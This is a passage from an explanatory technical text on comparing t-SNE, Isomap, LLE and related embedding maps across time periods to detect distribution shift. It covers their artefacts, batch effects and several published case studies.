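The table shows what happens to separate maps when the later period contains the same items as the earlier one, altered in one of the four simple ways. The last row adds a fifth change, which is roughly the effect of independent measurement noise.

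| Change in the later period | Isomap | LLE | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item moves by the same amount | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| The data spread out uniformly | Visible as a larger map | Hidden | Hidden |
| The groups change in relative size | Visible in the number of dots, but a disconnected group may vanish | Visible in the number of dots, but the groups may also move | Visible in the number of dots and the size of the islands |
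| A new group appears | Visible if the graph links it to the rest, otherwise deleted | Visible, but it can flatten the older groups | Visible as an island if it has enough items, at an arbitrary distance |
| Every squared distance grows by the same amount | Visible, but looks like spreading | Alters the weights | Hidden |

A uniform shift changes no distances and none of LLE's weights, so all three methods have the same solutions for both periods.

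Uniform spreading enlarges Isomap's map because it lengthens every path by the same factor. The half circle of five items, which Isomap laid out as a row 3.06 long, becomes a row 6.12 long when all distances double. The analyst also has to double ε, because the links between adjacent items grow from 0.765 to 1.53 and a radius of 1.1 would cut them all. The two maps must be drawn to the same scale, since plotting software usually stretches each picture to fit its frame. LLE fixes the variance of its map, and t-SNE adjusts its bandwidths to the spacing of the data, so neither shows the spread.

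However, a larger Isomap map can have more than one cause. If every squared distance on the half circle grows by 1 and the links stay the same, adjacent items are 1.26 apart and the row is 5.04 long, just as if the data had spread out by a factor of 1.65. In LLE, adding C to every squared distance adds (C/2) Σⱼ wⱼ², plus a constant, to the error that each item's weights minimise. This pushes the weights towards equality, as the diagonal correction does. The possible t-SNE maps stay exactly the same, and Bergam and colleagues used this property to build their impostor datasets.

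### Changes in the mix of groups

When groups change in relative size, all three methods plot more dots for one group and fewer for another, but the viewer must know which group is which to recognize the change. Suppose group A has 700 items and group B has 300, and the numbers later reverse. If the groups have the same shape, the two maps can be mirror images. Reflecting one of these maps doesn't change its meaning, so without labels the viewer would see no change.

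The maps can also suggest movement that did not happen. On an LLE map, disconnected groups move when their shares of the items change, even if no item moves in the original data. Some Isomap software keeps only the largest connected piece of the data. If the data form two disconnected groups, A and B, and A falls from 60% of the items to 40%, the earlier map shows only A and the later one only B.

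A small change in the mix can rearrange a PCA map, and PCA often supplies t-SNE's starting positions. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026) mapped 6,188 cells from the worm *C. elegans*, then duplicated some cells, favouring unusual ones, and mapped the data again. Adding 1% more cells changed the PCA map markedly. With 10% more, the average continuity of the cells whose scores varied most fell from 0.87 to 0.76. The continuity of MDS maps of the same data rose, so the effect depends on the method.

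A new group can also distort the older ones. In LLE, if the new group is disconnected from the older items, one of the two coordinates only separates the two groups. The other normally describes variation within just one of them, so one group becomes a line and the other a single dot. Older items that filled a sheet on the earlier map can therefore collapse to a line or a dot on the later one without having changed.

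### Changes that the maps invent

Real periods seldom contain the same items, so separate maps also differ because the samples differ. Methods with a random start can produce different maps even from the same data. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP with default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. The maps varied much more for some datasets than for others. For a set of three-dimensional circles, even the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run.

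A map can be wrong even if it looks the same in every run. Nylund and colleagues also mapped points from a three-dimensional Gaussian, which has no clusters. The median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single map, and both showed dense and sparse patches caused by random unevenness in the sample. A second sample from the same Gaussian would be uneven in other places, so its maps would probably agree with one another but differ from those of the first sample. An analyst who checked each period with several random seeds would then be wrongly confident that the distribution had changed.

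Perturbing the data gives a better check than changing the seed. Nylund and colleagues found that adding 1% or 5% noise before each run, then taking the median map, reduced the false patches without greatly affecting the quality scores. Hasan and colleagues describe DynamicViz, an existing tool that repeatedly resamples the data and measures how much the distances on the map vary. To compare two periods, an analyst can split the earlier one into random halves and map each half. The differences between those maps show how much separate fits vary when nothing has changed, so a difference between the periods deserves attention only if it is larger.

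### Starting each map from the last one

Maps can change even when the data do not, despite starting each map where the previous one finished to avoid random rearrangement. *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE* (Rauber, Falcão and Telea, 2016) tested this method on a sequence of 100 identical datasets. Each contained the same 2,000 images of handwritten digits, with each image represented by 512 numbers from a neural network trained for one epoch (one pass through its training data). The maps changed considerably between the first dataset and the fiftieth.

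This happened because t-SNE had not finished. Each map added 1,000 steps of optimisation to the total, so the first came after 1,000 steps and the fiftieth after 50,000. The dots were still moving between 50,000 and 100,000 steps, though more slowly. The result looks like a process that changes quickly and then settles down, which many people would expect to see in real data.

This method can also hide real change. Dots that are far apart exert very little force on each other, so t-SNE may be unable to undo an inherited layout that no longer fits the data. Rauber and colleagues mainly object that the analyst cannot control how strongly the old map influences the new one.

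### Identical starts and Procrustes alignment

Another fix is to give each item the same random starting position in every period. This removes one source of variation, but the forces on the dots still differ, and small early differences can send a cluster in another direction. Rauber and colleagues found that the clusters' positions still varied greatly between periods.

If the two periods have no items in common, the analyst can start both maps from PCA coordinates instead. Both sets of coordinates should use the same axes, because running PCA on each period separately can introduce false changes of its own. The map looks reflected if the second-largest direction of variation becomes the largest, since the two axes swap, and it rotates if the directions themselves turn.

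Procrustes alignment, which can bring two versions of an encoder into line, also works on finished maps. Let the rows of Y and Z hold the dots of the earlier and later maps, with the same item in the same row and each map centred on the origin. The method finds the rotation or reflection

Q* = argmin ‖ZQ − Y‖, subject to QᵀQ = I,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition ZᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which gives Q* = UVᵀ. *Representation Integrity in Temporal Graph Learning Methods* (2025) uses the same formula to align the high-dimensional representations of a changing network's nodes from one retraining to the next.

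Procrustes can correct a map that has turned or flipped, but not one whose islands have changed places, because rotations and reflections keep all the distances between dots. Suppose three islands of equal size lie in a row, with A at −10, B at 0 and C at 10. On the later map, A is at −10, C at 0 and B at 10. No rotation or reflection improves the fit, so B and C each stay 10 units from where they were. t-SNE's objective has nearly the same value for both arrangements, so they can arise from identical data. Some versions of Procrustes also rescale one map to fit the other, which would remove the only sign Isomap gives that the data have spread uniformly.

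### Dynamic t-SNE

Rauber and colleagues proposed computing all the maps together and penalising dots that move from one to the next. Their method, dynamic t-SNE, minimises

C = Σₜ C[t] + (λ/2N) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖pᵢ[t] − pᵢ[t+1]‖²,

where C[t] is the usual t-SNE cost for period t, N is the number of items, pᵢ[t] is the dot for item i in period t, and the last sum runs over consecutive periods. Setting λ to zero gives separate maps with identical starts. With a positive λ, each dot feels the usual t-SNE forces and a pull towards the midpoint of its positions in the periods before and after. In the first and last periods, the pull is towards its one neighbouring position.

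The penalty can be effective even when λ is small. If λ = 0.1 and a cluster containing a tenth of the items moves 20 units between two maps, the penalty is (0.1/2N) · (N/10) · 20² = 2. The ordinary t-SNE cost C[t] barely depends on where distant clusters are, so this penalty is enough to keep the cluster in place.

Rauber and colleagues considered making the penalty depend on how far each item moves in the original space, but decided against it. If all the items moved together, the distances between them would stay the same, but the adjusted penalty would let the whole map move. Dynamic t-SNE is therefore designed not to show such a shift.

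They first tested the method on ten Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, with 200 items in each. Over ten periods, every item moved towards its cluster's centre, covering 10% of the remaining distance each time. In the first period, a typical squared distance is 20 within a cluster and 22 between clusters, and individual pairs vary by about 3, so the clusters are hard to tell apart. By the tenth, the typical distances are 3 and 5, and the variation is well under 1. With λ = 0, the clusters moved around the map from period to period, even after they had become distinct. With λ = 0.1, they kept similar relative positions and only became more compact in later periods. Individual outliers were also easier to follow.

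The penalty works in both directions in time, so later structure can appear in earlier maps. Rauber and colleagues found that clear separation between clusters in late periods could increase their separation in early ones. If two earlier maps fit the data about equally well, the penalty favors the one that looks more like the later map. Suppose a group of patients begins to differ from the rest only after a treatment. Dynamic t-SNE might place them slightly apart beforehand, and a doctor could conclude that the difference already existed. Rauber and colleagues recommend comparing λ = 0 with a low value. To find out when a change began, the analyst should also check the distances between patients in the original earlier data, which the penalty does not affect.

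### Maps of a network's activations during training

Rauber and colleagues developed dynamic t-SNE partly to study how neural networks learn. Networks are convenient to study this way because researchers can put the same inputs through a network after every epoch and record its activations, the numbers that its units produce. Only the network changes between epochs, so any real movement on the map comes from the network.

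Their second test used 2,000 digit images from photographs of house numbers, each represented by 512 activations from the last hidden layer of an image classifier. They mapped the activations before training and after each of 100 epochs. The map from before training differed noticeably from all the later ones, and most of the improvement in the network's accuracy also came in the early epochs. After that, the clusters did not separate much further. Between epochs 24 and 25, the map changed abruptly with λ = 0 but smoothly with λ = 0.1.

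The smooth version is easier to follow but not clearly more accurate. The penalty makes the sequence smooth whether or not the network changes smoothly, and Rauber and colleagues said it was hard to tell whether the structure of the data varied much after the early epochs. The early change is better supported because accuracy is measured separately.

*NeuroMapper* (2022) uses Aligned-UMAP, which fits one UMAP map per epoch and penalises distance between the positions of the same input in adjacent epochs. The tool lets users compare well-fitted and overfitted versions of the image classifier ResNet-50 across training epochs.

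Another approach is to map the network's units instead of its inputs. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) did this for a digit classifier with three layers of 64 units, over 300 epochs. The method, M-PHATE, puts every unit at every epoch on one map. The map showed large jumps between early epochs and smaller steps as training converged, and units that responded to the same digit gradually moved together. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) extended the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. Large fluctuations in its maps coincided with changes in accuracy and loss. This is some evidence that the maps reflect real changes in training, but it does not establish that they reveal anything the loss curve misses. M-PHATE and two similar tools, DVI and TimeVis, analyse a network after training has finished, which *Neural Surveillance* (2024) describes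 as a drawback for monitoring training as it happens.

### Measuring the stability of a sequence of maps

Rauber and colleagues judged dynamic t-SNE by eye on two sequences, and a larger evaluation was less favourable. *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques* (Vernier, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods on ten datasets using twelve measures. The datasets included football players' statistics, sound recordings, drawings in progress and the internal states of neural networks. Each dataset followed a fixed set of 80 to 2,000 items over 10 to 108 time steps.

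Eight of the measures scored how well each map represented its own data. The other four scored stability by comparing how far an item moved in the original space between two time steps with how far its dot moved on the map. A method scores well on stability if dots move a lot only when their items do.

| Method | Faithfulness to each period | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate t-SNE maps | Best at keeping neighbours, poor at distances | Worst of all, on every dataset |
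| Separate PCA maps | Good at distances | Fairly low, because of reflections and rotations |
| t-SNE on all periods at once | Poor on most datasets | Slightly better than dynamic t-SNE |
| Dynamic t-SNE | About as good as t-SNE on all periods at once | Between separate t-SNE maps and t-SNE on all periods at once |
| PCA on all periods at once, and autoencoders | Good overall | Among the best |

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each item into a few numbers, here two, and learns to reconstruct the item from them. Like PCA fitted to all periods at once, it applies one fixed formula to every item, so an item that doesn't change can't move on the map. Dynamic t-SNE was very sensitive to its settings. On two datasets, one of sorting algorithms running and one of programs learning to drive a car up a hill, it showed neither the structure of the data nor any sensible movement.

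Part of this disappointing result comes from a disagreement about what stability means. Vernier and colleagues want a dot to move when its item moves. Rauber and colleagues, who designed dynamic t-SNE, deliberately avoided that rule because t-SNE maps show only relative positions. If a whole dataset shifted uniformly, they would want the map to stay still, but staying still would lower its stability scores. But this disagreement doesn't explain the method's low scores for neighbours and distances, or its outright failure on two datasets.

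Vernier, Comba and Telea (2021), in *Guided Stable Dynamic Projections*, tried to combine t-SNE's preservation of neighbours with the stability of PCA. Their first method, PCD-tSNE, finds the two main PCA axes of all the periods together, then runs t-SNE with an extra force of adjustable strength λ that pulls each dot towards its place on those axes. Their second, LD-tSNE, fixes landmark points on the map, which attract or repel the dots according to how similar the items are. In a comparison of 13 methods on the same ten datasets, PCD-tSNE preserved distances best and was the third most stable. Only separate maps and maps that continued from the previous period preserved neighbours better, and both were much less stable. LD-tSNE scored in the top half for distances, neighbours and stability.

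The 2021 study also mapped 1,000 images over 30 epochs of a classifier's training and drew each image's path across the map. The researchers expected the paths to start together and spread smoothly into ten clusters, one for each class. Only four of the 13 methods, including both new ones, produced this pattern. The expectation came partly from an earlier t-SNE map of a network trained on an easier task, so the test favors maps that look like that one. The scores on the ten datasets are stronger evidence for PCD-tSNE than this test.

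*The Rashomon Effect for Visualizing High-Dimensional Data* (2026) also uses PCA, aligning maps with the principal components while keeping their local structure. If an analyst used the same components for both periods, the two maps would share a common orientation.

### When the periods have no items in common

Dynamic t-SNE needs the same items in every period, a limitation that matters more than its scores. Its penalty compares an item's dot with the same item's dot in the next period, so it can't be used when the items differ, as with papers published in 1990 and in 2020, or with the two independent samples typical of questions about distribution shift. Aligned-UMAP also needs at least some items in common. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRIS* that single-cell data have none, since the cells differ from one time point to the next. The stability scores also need shared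 items, so Hasan and colleagues scored each map only against its own data when they added or removed items. That shows whether two maps are equally faithful, but not whether the two periods are alike.

When few items recur between periods, some researchers link similar items instead. Dadu, Satone and colleagues (2023, *Application of Aligned-UMAP to longitudinal biomedical studies*) had 2,836 brain scans but few repeat scans of the same person, so they linked scans of people of similar ages within the same diagnosis group, such as dementia or Parkinson's disease. The resulting map showed a separate course of ageing for each diagnosis. However, the links pulled together scans with the same diagnosis, so some of that separation may come from the method.

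*Compound-SNE* (Cess and Haghverdi, 2024) links groups instead of items. It first uses Procrustes analysis to align the groups' centres in the PCA coordinates, which sets the starting positions for t-SNE. During the t-SNE run it adds a term, λ Σₖ dₖ, where dₖ is the squared distance between the centre of group k on the new map and its centre on a reference map. The sum covers only groups that both samples contain, so the term does not pull on a group that exists only in the later period. On bone marrow cells from six people, the method placed matching cell types in similar positions while keeping much of the shape that each cluster had on a separate map. Methods that altered the data to mix the samples aligned the maps better, but erased much of what was specific to each person.

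The analyst has to know the groups in advance or find them by clustering, and must assume that each label refers to the same group in both periods. If cells of one type changed so much that they resembled another type, the extra term would still pull them towards their old position. Compound-SNE is therefore useful for comparing the structure within each group across periods, but not for judging whether the groups have moved relative to one another. Cess and Haghverdi also warn against comparing the density of cells across the maps.

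*Unsupervised Manifold Alignment with Joint Multidimensional Scaling* (2022) needs neither shared items nor labels. It looks for a correspondence between two datasets while placing both on one two-dimensional map. The method suits datasets known to have the same structure, such as two kinds of measurement on similar cells. It detects change poorly because a successful alignment brings the two periods together even if every item has shifted.

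### Building time into the map

Other recent methods use time when computing the layout. *Uncovering Temporal Patterns in Visualizations of High-Dimensional Data* (Poličar and Zupan, 2024) draws one t-SNE map with arrows between successive observations and adds two terms to the loss function. One favours short arrows. The other penalizes each pair of nearby arrows by (1 − cos θ)², where θ is the angle between them. The penalty is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular arrows and 4 for opposite arrows. This made cycles and other patterns much easier to see. But the terms favour smooth, parallel paths whatever the data contain, so a tidy flow of arrows is weak evidence of a trend. The method also needs a known order that links one item to the next, as in a series of daily measurements.

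Ondov and colleagues avoid links altogether. Their method, IRIS, uses distance from the centre of a circular map to show time, with the oldest items on the inside and the newest on the outside. An item's radius is

r = ζ + (1 − ζ) t^s,

where t is its date rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ζ is the radius of the hole in the middle, and s is a positive number that the software chooses so that the dots fill the space evenly. Only the angle of each dot depends on the high-dimensional data. The software adjusts the angles so that similar items lie in similar directions. On five biomedical datasets, IRIS grouped items of the same class nearly as well as UMAP and showed their dates far better.

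Because the date sets the radius, the earlier and later periods always occupy different rings, even if both are samples from the same distribution. Evidence of change therefore has to come from the angles, not from the gap between the rings. An example is a direction in which the outer ring is crowded and the inner ring is empty.

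## Fitting one map to both periods

A joint fit puts both periods on the same coordinates. The analyst pools the items, runs Isomap, LLE or t-SNE once on all of them, and colours the points by period afterwards, so the dates do not affect the layout. A rotation or chance rearrangement of the clusters affects both periods alike, so it cannot be mistaken for a difference between them. A joint fit can also reveal a uniform shift, which separate maps hide.

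If both periods come from the same distribution, an item's date is unrelated to its neighbours, so each part of the map should contain the two colours in roughly the same proportion as the whole pool. With 6,000 earlier and 4,000 later items, an item's 30 nearest neighbours would include about 18 earlier and 12 later ones, though splits of 15 to 15 or 21 to 9 would often occur by chance.

### What mixed and separate colours mean

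With Isomap, a slightly larger shift can turn a map that hides the shift completely into one that leaves out a period. Suppose the earlier items densely cover a flat sheet 10 units square, and the later items cover an identical sheet 0.5 above it. If Isomap links items within ε = 0.6 of each other, it links the two sheets, and paths between distant items are almost the same length as on a single sheet. The map's two dimensions show the sheets' length and width, so the two periods' colours mix although every item has moved. If the gap is 0.7, no link joins the sheets and the path lengths between them are infinite. The original version of Isomap then keeps only one sheet, so the map shows only one period.

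A nearest-neighbour graph may have only a few links between the two periods. Every path from one period to the other then runs through those links, so a handful of items determines how far apart the periods appear on the map. Some software adds a link when the graph is disconnected, which has the same effect.

If the neighbour graph does not connect the two periods, one of the LLE map's two coordinates takes one value for all the earlier items and another for all the later ones, which leaves one coordinate for all remaining structure. The gap between the two values depends only on each period's share of the items, so it does not show how far the data have moved. Mixed colours are also weak evidence that the data have not changed, since LLE's objective does not penalise placing distant items close together.

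If the colours separate in a t-SNE map, most items have their nearest neighbours in their own period. The width of the gap is a poor measure of the size of the change, because t-SNE exaggerates clusters. If the colours mix, the neighbours come from both periods, but the distributions can still differ in ways that neighbours don't reveal.

Suppose the earlier items have 50 independent coordinates of variance 1, and the later items are spread evenly around the same centre but 1.5 times as widely. Squared distances then average 100 between two earlier items, 162.5 between an earlier and a later item, and 225 between two later items. The nearest neighbours of the earlier items, and of most later items, are therefore earlier items. The map would probably show a compact earlier group with later dots scattered around it, which fits Arora and colleagues' proof that t-SNE shows the tighter of two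 such groups as a cluster.

When existing groups change in relative size, no gap appears between the colours. If group A falls from 700 items to 300 while group B grows from 300 to 700, each island contains both colours, 70 to 30 in one and 30 to 70 in the other. A viewer may see only two mixed islands, so counting the points of each colour in each island is better. A new group is easier to notice because it has only one colour.

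### A change that a joint map can miss

In the same example, each item has 50 independent, normally distributed coordinates of variance 1, and each period has a sample of 1,000 items. The difference between two items in one coordinate has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Over 50 coordinates, the squared distance has mean 100 and standard deviation √(50 × 8) = 20.

Adding 0.2 to every coordinate of every later item raises the average squared distance between an earlier and a later item by 0.2² = 0.04 per coordinate, or 2 in total. That is a tenth of the standard deviation of the squared distances, so neighbours hardly change and the colours mix. But the difference between the two periods' averages in any one coordinate has a standard error of √(2/1,000) = 0.045, so the shift is about 4.5 standard errors in each of the 50 coordinates and would be obvious from comparing the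 averages.

| Move in every coordinate | Added to squared distances between periods | Move in standard errors, per coordinate | Share of an item's 30 nearest neighbours that come from its own period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.5 | About 57% |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 11 | More than 80% |
| 1 | 50 | 22 | Almost all |

A move of 1 adds 50 to the squared distances, which is 2.5 standard deviations, and splits the map into two islands. Even for the smaller move that the map misses, checking whether an item's 50 coordinates add up to more than 5 gives the right period 76% of the time. The sum works because the small moves all point the same way, so they accumulate faster than the noise. A distance ignores direction and combines the noise of all 50 coordinates.

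A change is no easier to see on the map when it is all in one coordinate. If one coordinate rises by 1.41 and the others stay the same, the squared distances between periods again grow by only 2, although the rise is 32 standard errors. More data does not help much either. With 100,000 items per period, a shift of 0.02 in every coordinate is 4.5 standard errors in each but adds only 0.02 to the squared distances.

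PCA does better on this example. The shift of 0.2 raises the variance of the pooled data to 1.5 along its direction and leaves it at 1 in every other direction. With 2,000 items, that is enough for the first principal component to point roughly along the shift, so the PCA map would show two overlapping clouds with different centres. A t-SNE map that started from PCA coordinates might then show a faint colour gradient. Real data often vary much more in other directions than along the direction of the change, and the first two components would then miss the change.

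Mapping averages instead of items can also expose a small shift. For example, the analyst could split each period at random into 20 sets of 50 items and map the 40 set averages. Averaging divides the squared distances by 50, so their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 0.4. The shift still adds 2, which is now five standard deviations, so the colours separate. However, this method misses any change that leaves the mean in place, such as a uniform spread.

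### Batch effects

A joint map can also split when nothing of interest has changed. Suppose a technician recalibrates one instrument between the periods, and one of the 50 coordinates rises by 7.1 in every later item. This adds about 50 to the squared distances between periods and splits the map as thoroughly as a move of 1 in all 50 coordinates. A change of units can do the same, so the analyst should fix the scale of each feature before pooling the periods.

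Weaker batch effects can split data that form tight groups. If the squared distance between members of a group averages only 10, an offset of 0.5 in each of the 50 coordinates raises the average between members measured in different periods to 22.5. Each group then splits into two clusters on the map, one for each period. When every group splits this way, the analyst should suspect the measurements, because real changes seldom affect all groups equally. However, a real change common to all the items would produce the same pattern.

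The strongest check is to measure the same items in both periods, for example by rerunning stored laboratory samples or putting old documents through the new processing steps. If an item's two measurements land on islands of different colours, the measurement process has changed. Without such items, adjusting the data until the colours mix can remove a real change along with the artefact.

Text has batch effects too, and one of them created misleading clusters on the PubMed map. González-Márquez and colleagues found that abstracts that broke off mid-sentence lay close together in the encoder's output, and t-SNE drew them as separate clusters. These clusters reflected how the database stored the papers. The team removed 27,000 unfinished abstracts, identified by the lack of a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark at the end. They also deleted notices that an abstract had been truncated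 at a given number of words, and the titles of subsections within abstracts. If a database truncates abstracts only in certain years, such a cluster will have one colour on a map coloured by year, and a viewer could easily mistake it for a new research topic.

### Unequal samples, drawing order and perplexity

A joint map can also mislead because of the order in which the software draws the dots. Suppose each period has 100,000 items, spread evenly over a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and each dot is 5 pixels wide and covers about 20 pixels. If the software draws the later period on top of the earlier one, the later colour covers about 86% of the picture and the earlier colour only 12%. Reversing the order swaps these percentages. Drawing the dots in random order removes this bias, and transparent dots help when there are not too many of them.

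Beyond some number of dots, it is better to draw densities. *WizMap* (2023) presents a tool for exploring large maps and applies it to 63,000 papers on computational linguistics. The software estimates a smooth density for each year from 1980 to 2022 and draws it over the density of all years combined, so the viewer can see where each year's papers fall within the whole collection. *Relationship between conservation biology and ecology shown through machine reading* describes a similar approach for articles from 16 journals. The researchers reduced 50 topic scores per article to two dimensions with t-SNE, smoothed the dots into a landscape of peaks and valleys, and divided the articles into three periods between 2000 and 2014. They also estimated the diversity of topics in each field over time as a second measure of change.

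t-SNE misrepresents how crowded a region is, and plotting densities does not correct this. It is safer to plot, for each item, the proportion of its neighbours in the original space that come from each period, because that proportion does not depend on the layout.

The size of the dots can also favour one period. *Bibliometric Analysis of NIME References and Citations* (2023) includes a t-SNE map of papers from a conference on new musical instruments, where colour shows the year and dot size shows the number of citations. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so their dots will tend to be larger and cover more of the map. Papers from 2009 to 2013 were spread evenly, while more recent ones crowded the left side. The researchers offered this as a lead for further investigation, and the map supports no more than that. They reported a consistent result when they repeated the process,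 but repeating it would not reveal a fault in the data. They also found that one very tight cluster interfered with the rest of the data while t-SNE ran.

When the periods differ greatly in size, the smaller one can be hard to judge. If the pool contains 10,000 earlier items and 500 later ones, a well-mixed map has about 20 earlier dots for every later one, and some small areas will contain no later dots by chance. Drawing 500 items at random from the earlier period gives a fairer comparison. The analyst should repeat this with several random draws, because each draw discards 95% of the earlier data and could miss a small group that was there all along.

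The choice of perplexity matters more in a joint fit than in a separate one, because the analyst is looking for groups of one colour. If the later period contains a new group with fewer items than the perplexity, the group may blend into its surroundings. A low perplexity can split well-mixed data into false groups. Suppose it breaks 2,000 well-mixed items, half from each period, into about 130 clumps of 15. By chance, about 3.5% of the clumps will have at least 12 dots of one colour, so four or five will look specific to one period. The analyst should look for groups that persist over a range of perplexities, then count their colours.

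Memory limits the choice of perplexity for very large pools. To save memory, González-Márquez and colleagues replaced perplexity with equal weights for each paper's ten nearest neighbours. They ran t-SNE for 2,250 steps instead of the usual 750. Even so, only 6.2% of a paper's ten nearest neighbours on the map were among its ten nearest in the original space. *A Large Language Model–Powered Map of Metabolomics Research* reports 33% for a smaller collection of abstracts with the same encoder, and 14% when the map was made with UMAP. On a map of 20 million papers, the colours can show how broad areas differ in age but are a poor guide to the surroundings of any one paper.

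### Oil-platform orders

*Addressing distributional shifts in operations management* (Senoner, Kratzwald and colleagues, 2023) is a clear published example of using a joint t-SNE map to judge whether two periods differ. The researchers wanted to predict how long Aker Solutions, a Norwegian company, would take to produce each pipe section for oil platforms. The company had records of 5,830 sections made for a floating production vessel between January and September 2019, and 3,866 made for the modification of an existing platform between September 2019 and April 2020. Each record had 20 features, including length, weight, number of welds and operating pressure.

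On the t-SNE map, the two orders formed largely separate clusters, which the researchers called "strong evidence" that the specifications were substantially different. They then trained a classifier to tell which order a section came from and tested it on sections it had not seen. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen section from one order above a randomly chosen section from the other, where 0.5 means guessing. The AUC was consistently 1.0 over 100 different splits of the data.

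The classifier result is much stronger evidence than the map. It comes from all 20 original features and unseen sections, and it has a known value for "no difference". The main features that distinguished the orders included minimum design temperature, insulation thickness and test pressure. These are plausible differences between two engineering projects, so a recording artefact is less likely. The map alone could not have shown this, because a change in how the company recorded one feature could also have produced two islands.

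Neither result measures how much the difference matters. A classifier reaches an AUC of 1.0 if a single feature never takes the same value in both orders, even if that feature has no bearing on production. Average production time rose from 32.0 to 35.2 days, a statistically significant but modest change. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of time from that of the customer, because the two orders did not overlap. The data changed because the company began a different project, and a third order could differ from both or resemble the first.

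### Android malware by year

LAMDA is a collection of 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, without 2015, that researchers built to study how malicious software changes. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, describe each app by 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera. They set t-SNE maps of individual years beside a table of Jeffreys divergences, which measure how much the features' distributions differ between each pair of years. For a feature present in a share p of one year's apps and a share q of another's, the divergence is

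J = (p − q) · ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))].

It is zero when the shares are equal. A feature that rises from 10% of apps to 20% scores 0.08.

Haque and colleagues call the maps "year-wise" projections but do not say whether they ran t-SNE once on all the years or separately on each. The code instructions on the page for IQSeC Lab's *LAMDA* identify the script that draws the maps but not which method it uses, so a reader would have to check the script. If the team fitted each year separately, differences in position mean nothing, and differences in scatter may come from the random start or the number of items. If they fitted all the years together, positions are comparable between years, but scatter is still unreliable because t-SNE does not preserve density.

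The researchers noted that malware looked more scattered in 2016 and 2017 than in 2013 and 2014, and cautioned that this might reflect either growing diversity or sparsity. They used the Jeffreys divergence because t-SNE distorts distances. In their discussion, however, they wrote that the maps reveal increasingly fragmented clusters, without repeating the caution. Sample size is an obvious alternative explanation for the scatter in 2017, when the collection has 21,359 malicious apps compared with 45,134 in 2016. The problem is extreme in the full set of yearly maps, since the collection contains only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, and 23 points will look scattered whatever they represent.

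The divergences generally grew with the gap between years and reached 7.0 between 2014 and 2025. This supports the conclusion that the data changed, but the share of malware also fell, from 45% of the 2014 apps to 0.05% of the 2025 apps. If the divergence covers malicious and benign apps together, part of it comes from this drop. That part would reflect how many malicious apps the team could find and label, even if malware itself had stayed the same.

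The t-SNE maps add little to the evidence from antivirus labels and detectors. The labels, which sort most malware into families of related programs, better support the claim of fragmentation. Apps that were the only known member of their family made up 3% of malicious apps in 2013, 5% in 2014, 13% in 2016 and 42% in 2017. The best evidence of change in general is the performance of detectors trained on the earliest years. One of them, LightGBM, missed 1.7% of malicious apps from months of 2013 and 2014 that the researchers had held back from training, and an average of 64.1% of those from 2018 to 2025. The shrinking samples are not enough to explain that rise, because the share of malware that a detector misses does not depend directly on how much malware the sample contains.

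### A map as evidence for a drift detector

In *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*, Wan, Liang and Yoon (2024) used t-SNE to argue that their detector, MCD-DD, works. MCD-DD uses a neural network to encode a sample of items from each short time window of a data stream, averages the encodings, and reports a drift when the distance between the averages of two successive windows exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold from the distances between samples taken within the same window.

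For the t-SNE test, the researchers generated data from seven distributions, including normal, uniform and gamma distributions. Each dot represented a set of 500 data points, coloured by distribution. They drew one map of the original data and one of each of three methods' representations. The colours were mixed together on the map of the original data and separated best on the map for MCD-DD, which the researchers said "justifies the superior performance" of their method.

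The map shows that the encoder separates these seven distributions, which is a useful check but weak evidence of quality. t-SNE exaggerates clusters, so a wider gap on one map than on another does not mean that one representation separates the distributions better. The choice of distributions also handicaps any method that compares plain averages, because six have a mean of 20 and the seventh has a mean of 17.7. Most importantly, the map tests whether sets of 500 points from fixed distributions look different, while a detector has to find changes in a stream as they happen and avoid false alarms.

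Wan and colleagues also measured detection directly, with more mixed results than the map suggests. On the seven artificial streams, at least 98% of MCD-DD's alarms were correct on average. But on a stream that changed by small steps it missed many drifts, and its F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed drifts into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.44. An older method with a fixed formula scored 0.71. On recordings of brain activity with eyes open and closed, MCD-DD scored 0.23 and the best competitor scored 0.64. MCD-DD beat its competitors on three streams of insect-sensor data, although on one of them only 18% of its alarms were correct. A reader could not have predicted these results from the map's seven neat clusters, so the detection scores are better evidence of how well MCD-DD works.

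### Maps of literature coloured by year

Joint fits suit large collections of documents because researchers can encode all the texts with one model and every text has a date. The PubMed map is the best example of a joint map that led to confirmed findings about change. Colouring it by year showed that papers of similar age tended to lie together. González-Márquez and colleagues measured this by predicting each paper's year from its ten nearest neighbours. The typical error was 8.4 years in the original 768 dimensions, 10.2 years on the map and 12.4 years by chance, so the map kept a little over half of the original improvement over chance. They think papers of similar age lie together mainly because topics change, though changes in writing style and vocabulary may contribute.

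The bright island of papers from 2020 and 2021 prompted the hypothesis that Covid-19 research was unusually isolated. About 85% of the papers on the island were about Covid-19, and the rest concerned other respiratory epidemics. The hypothesis held in the original space, where Covid-19 papers had more neighbours on their own subject than HIV/AIDS papers did. It also held in the representation built from word counts, where the figures were 76.2% for Covid-19 and 62.3% for HIV/AIDS. Two representations built so differently are unlikely to share the same artefact. The new disease's name explained only part of the similarity between the papers.

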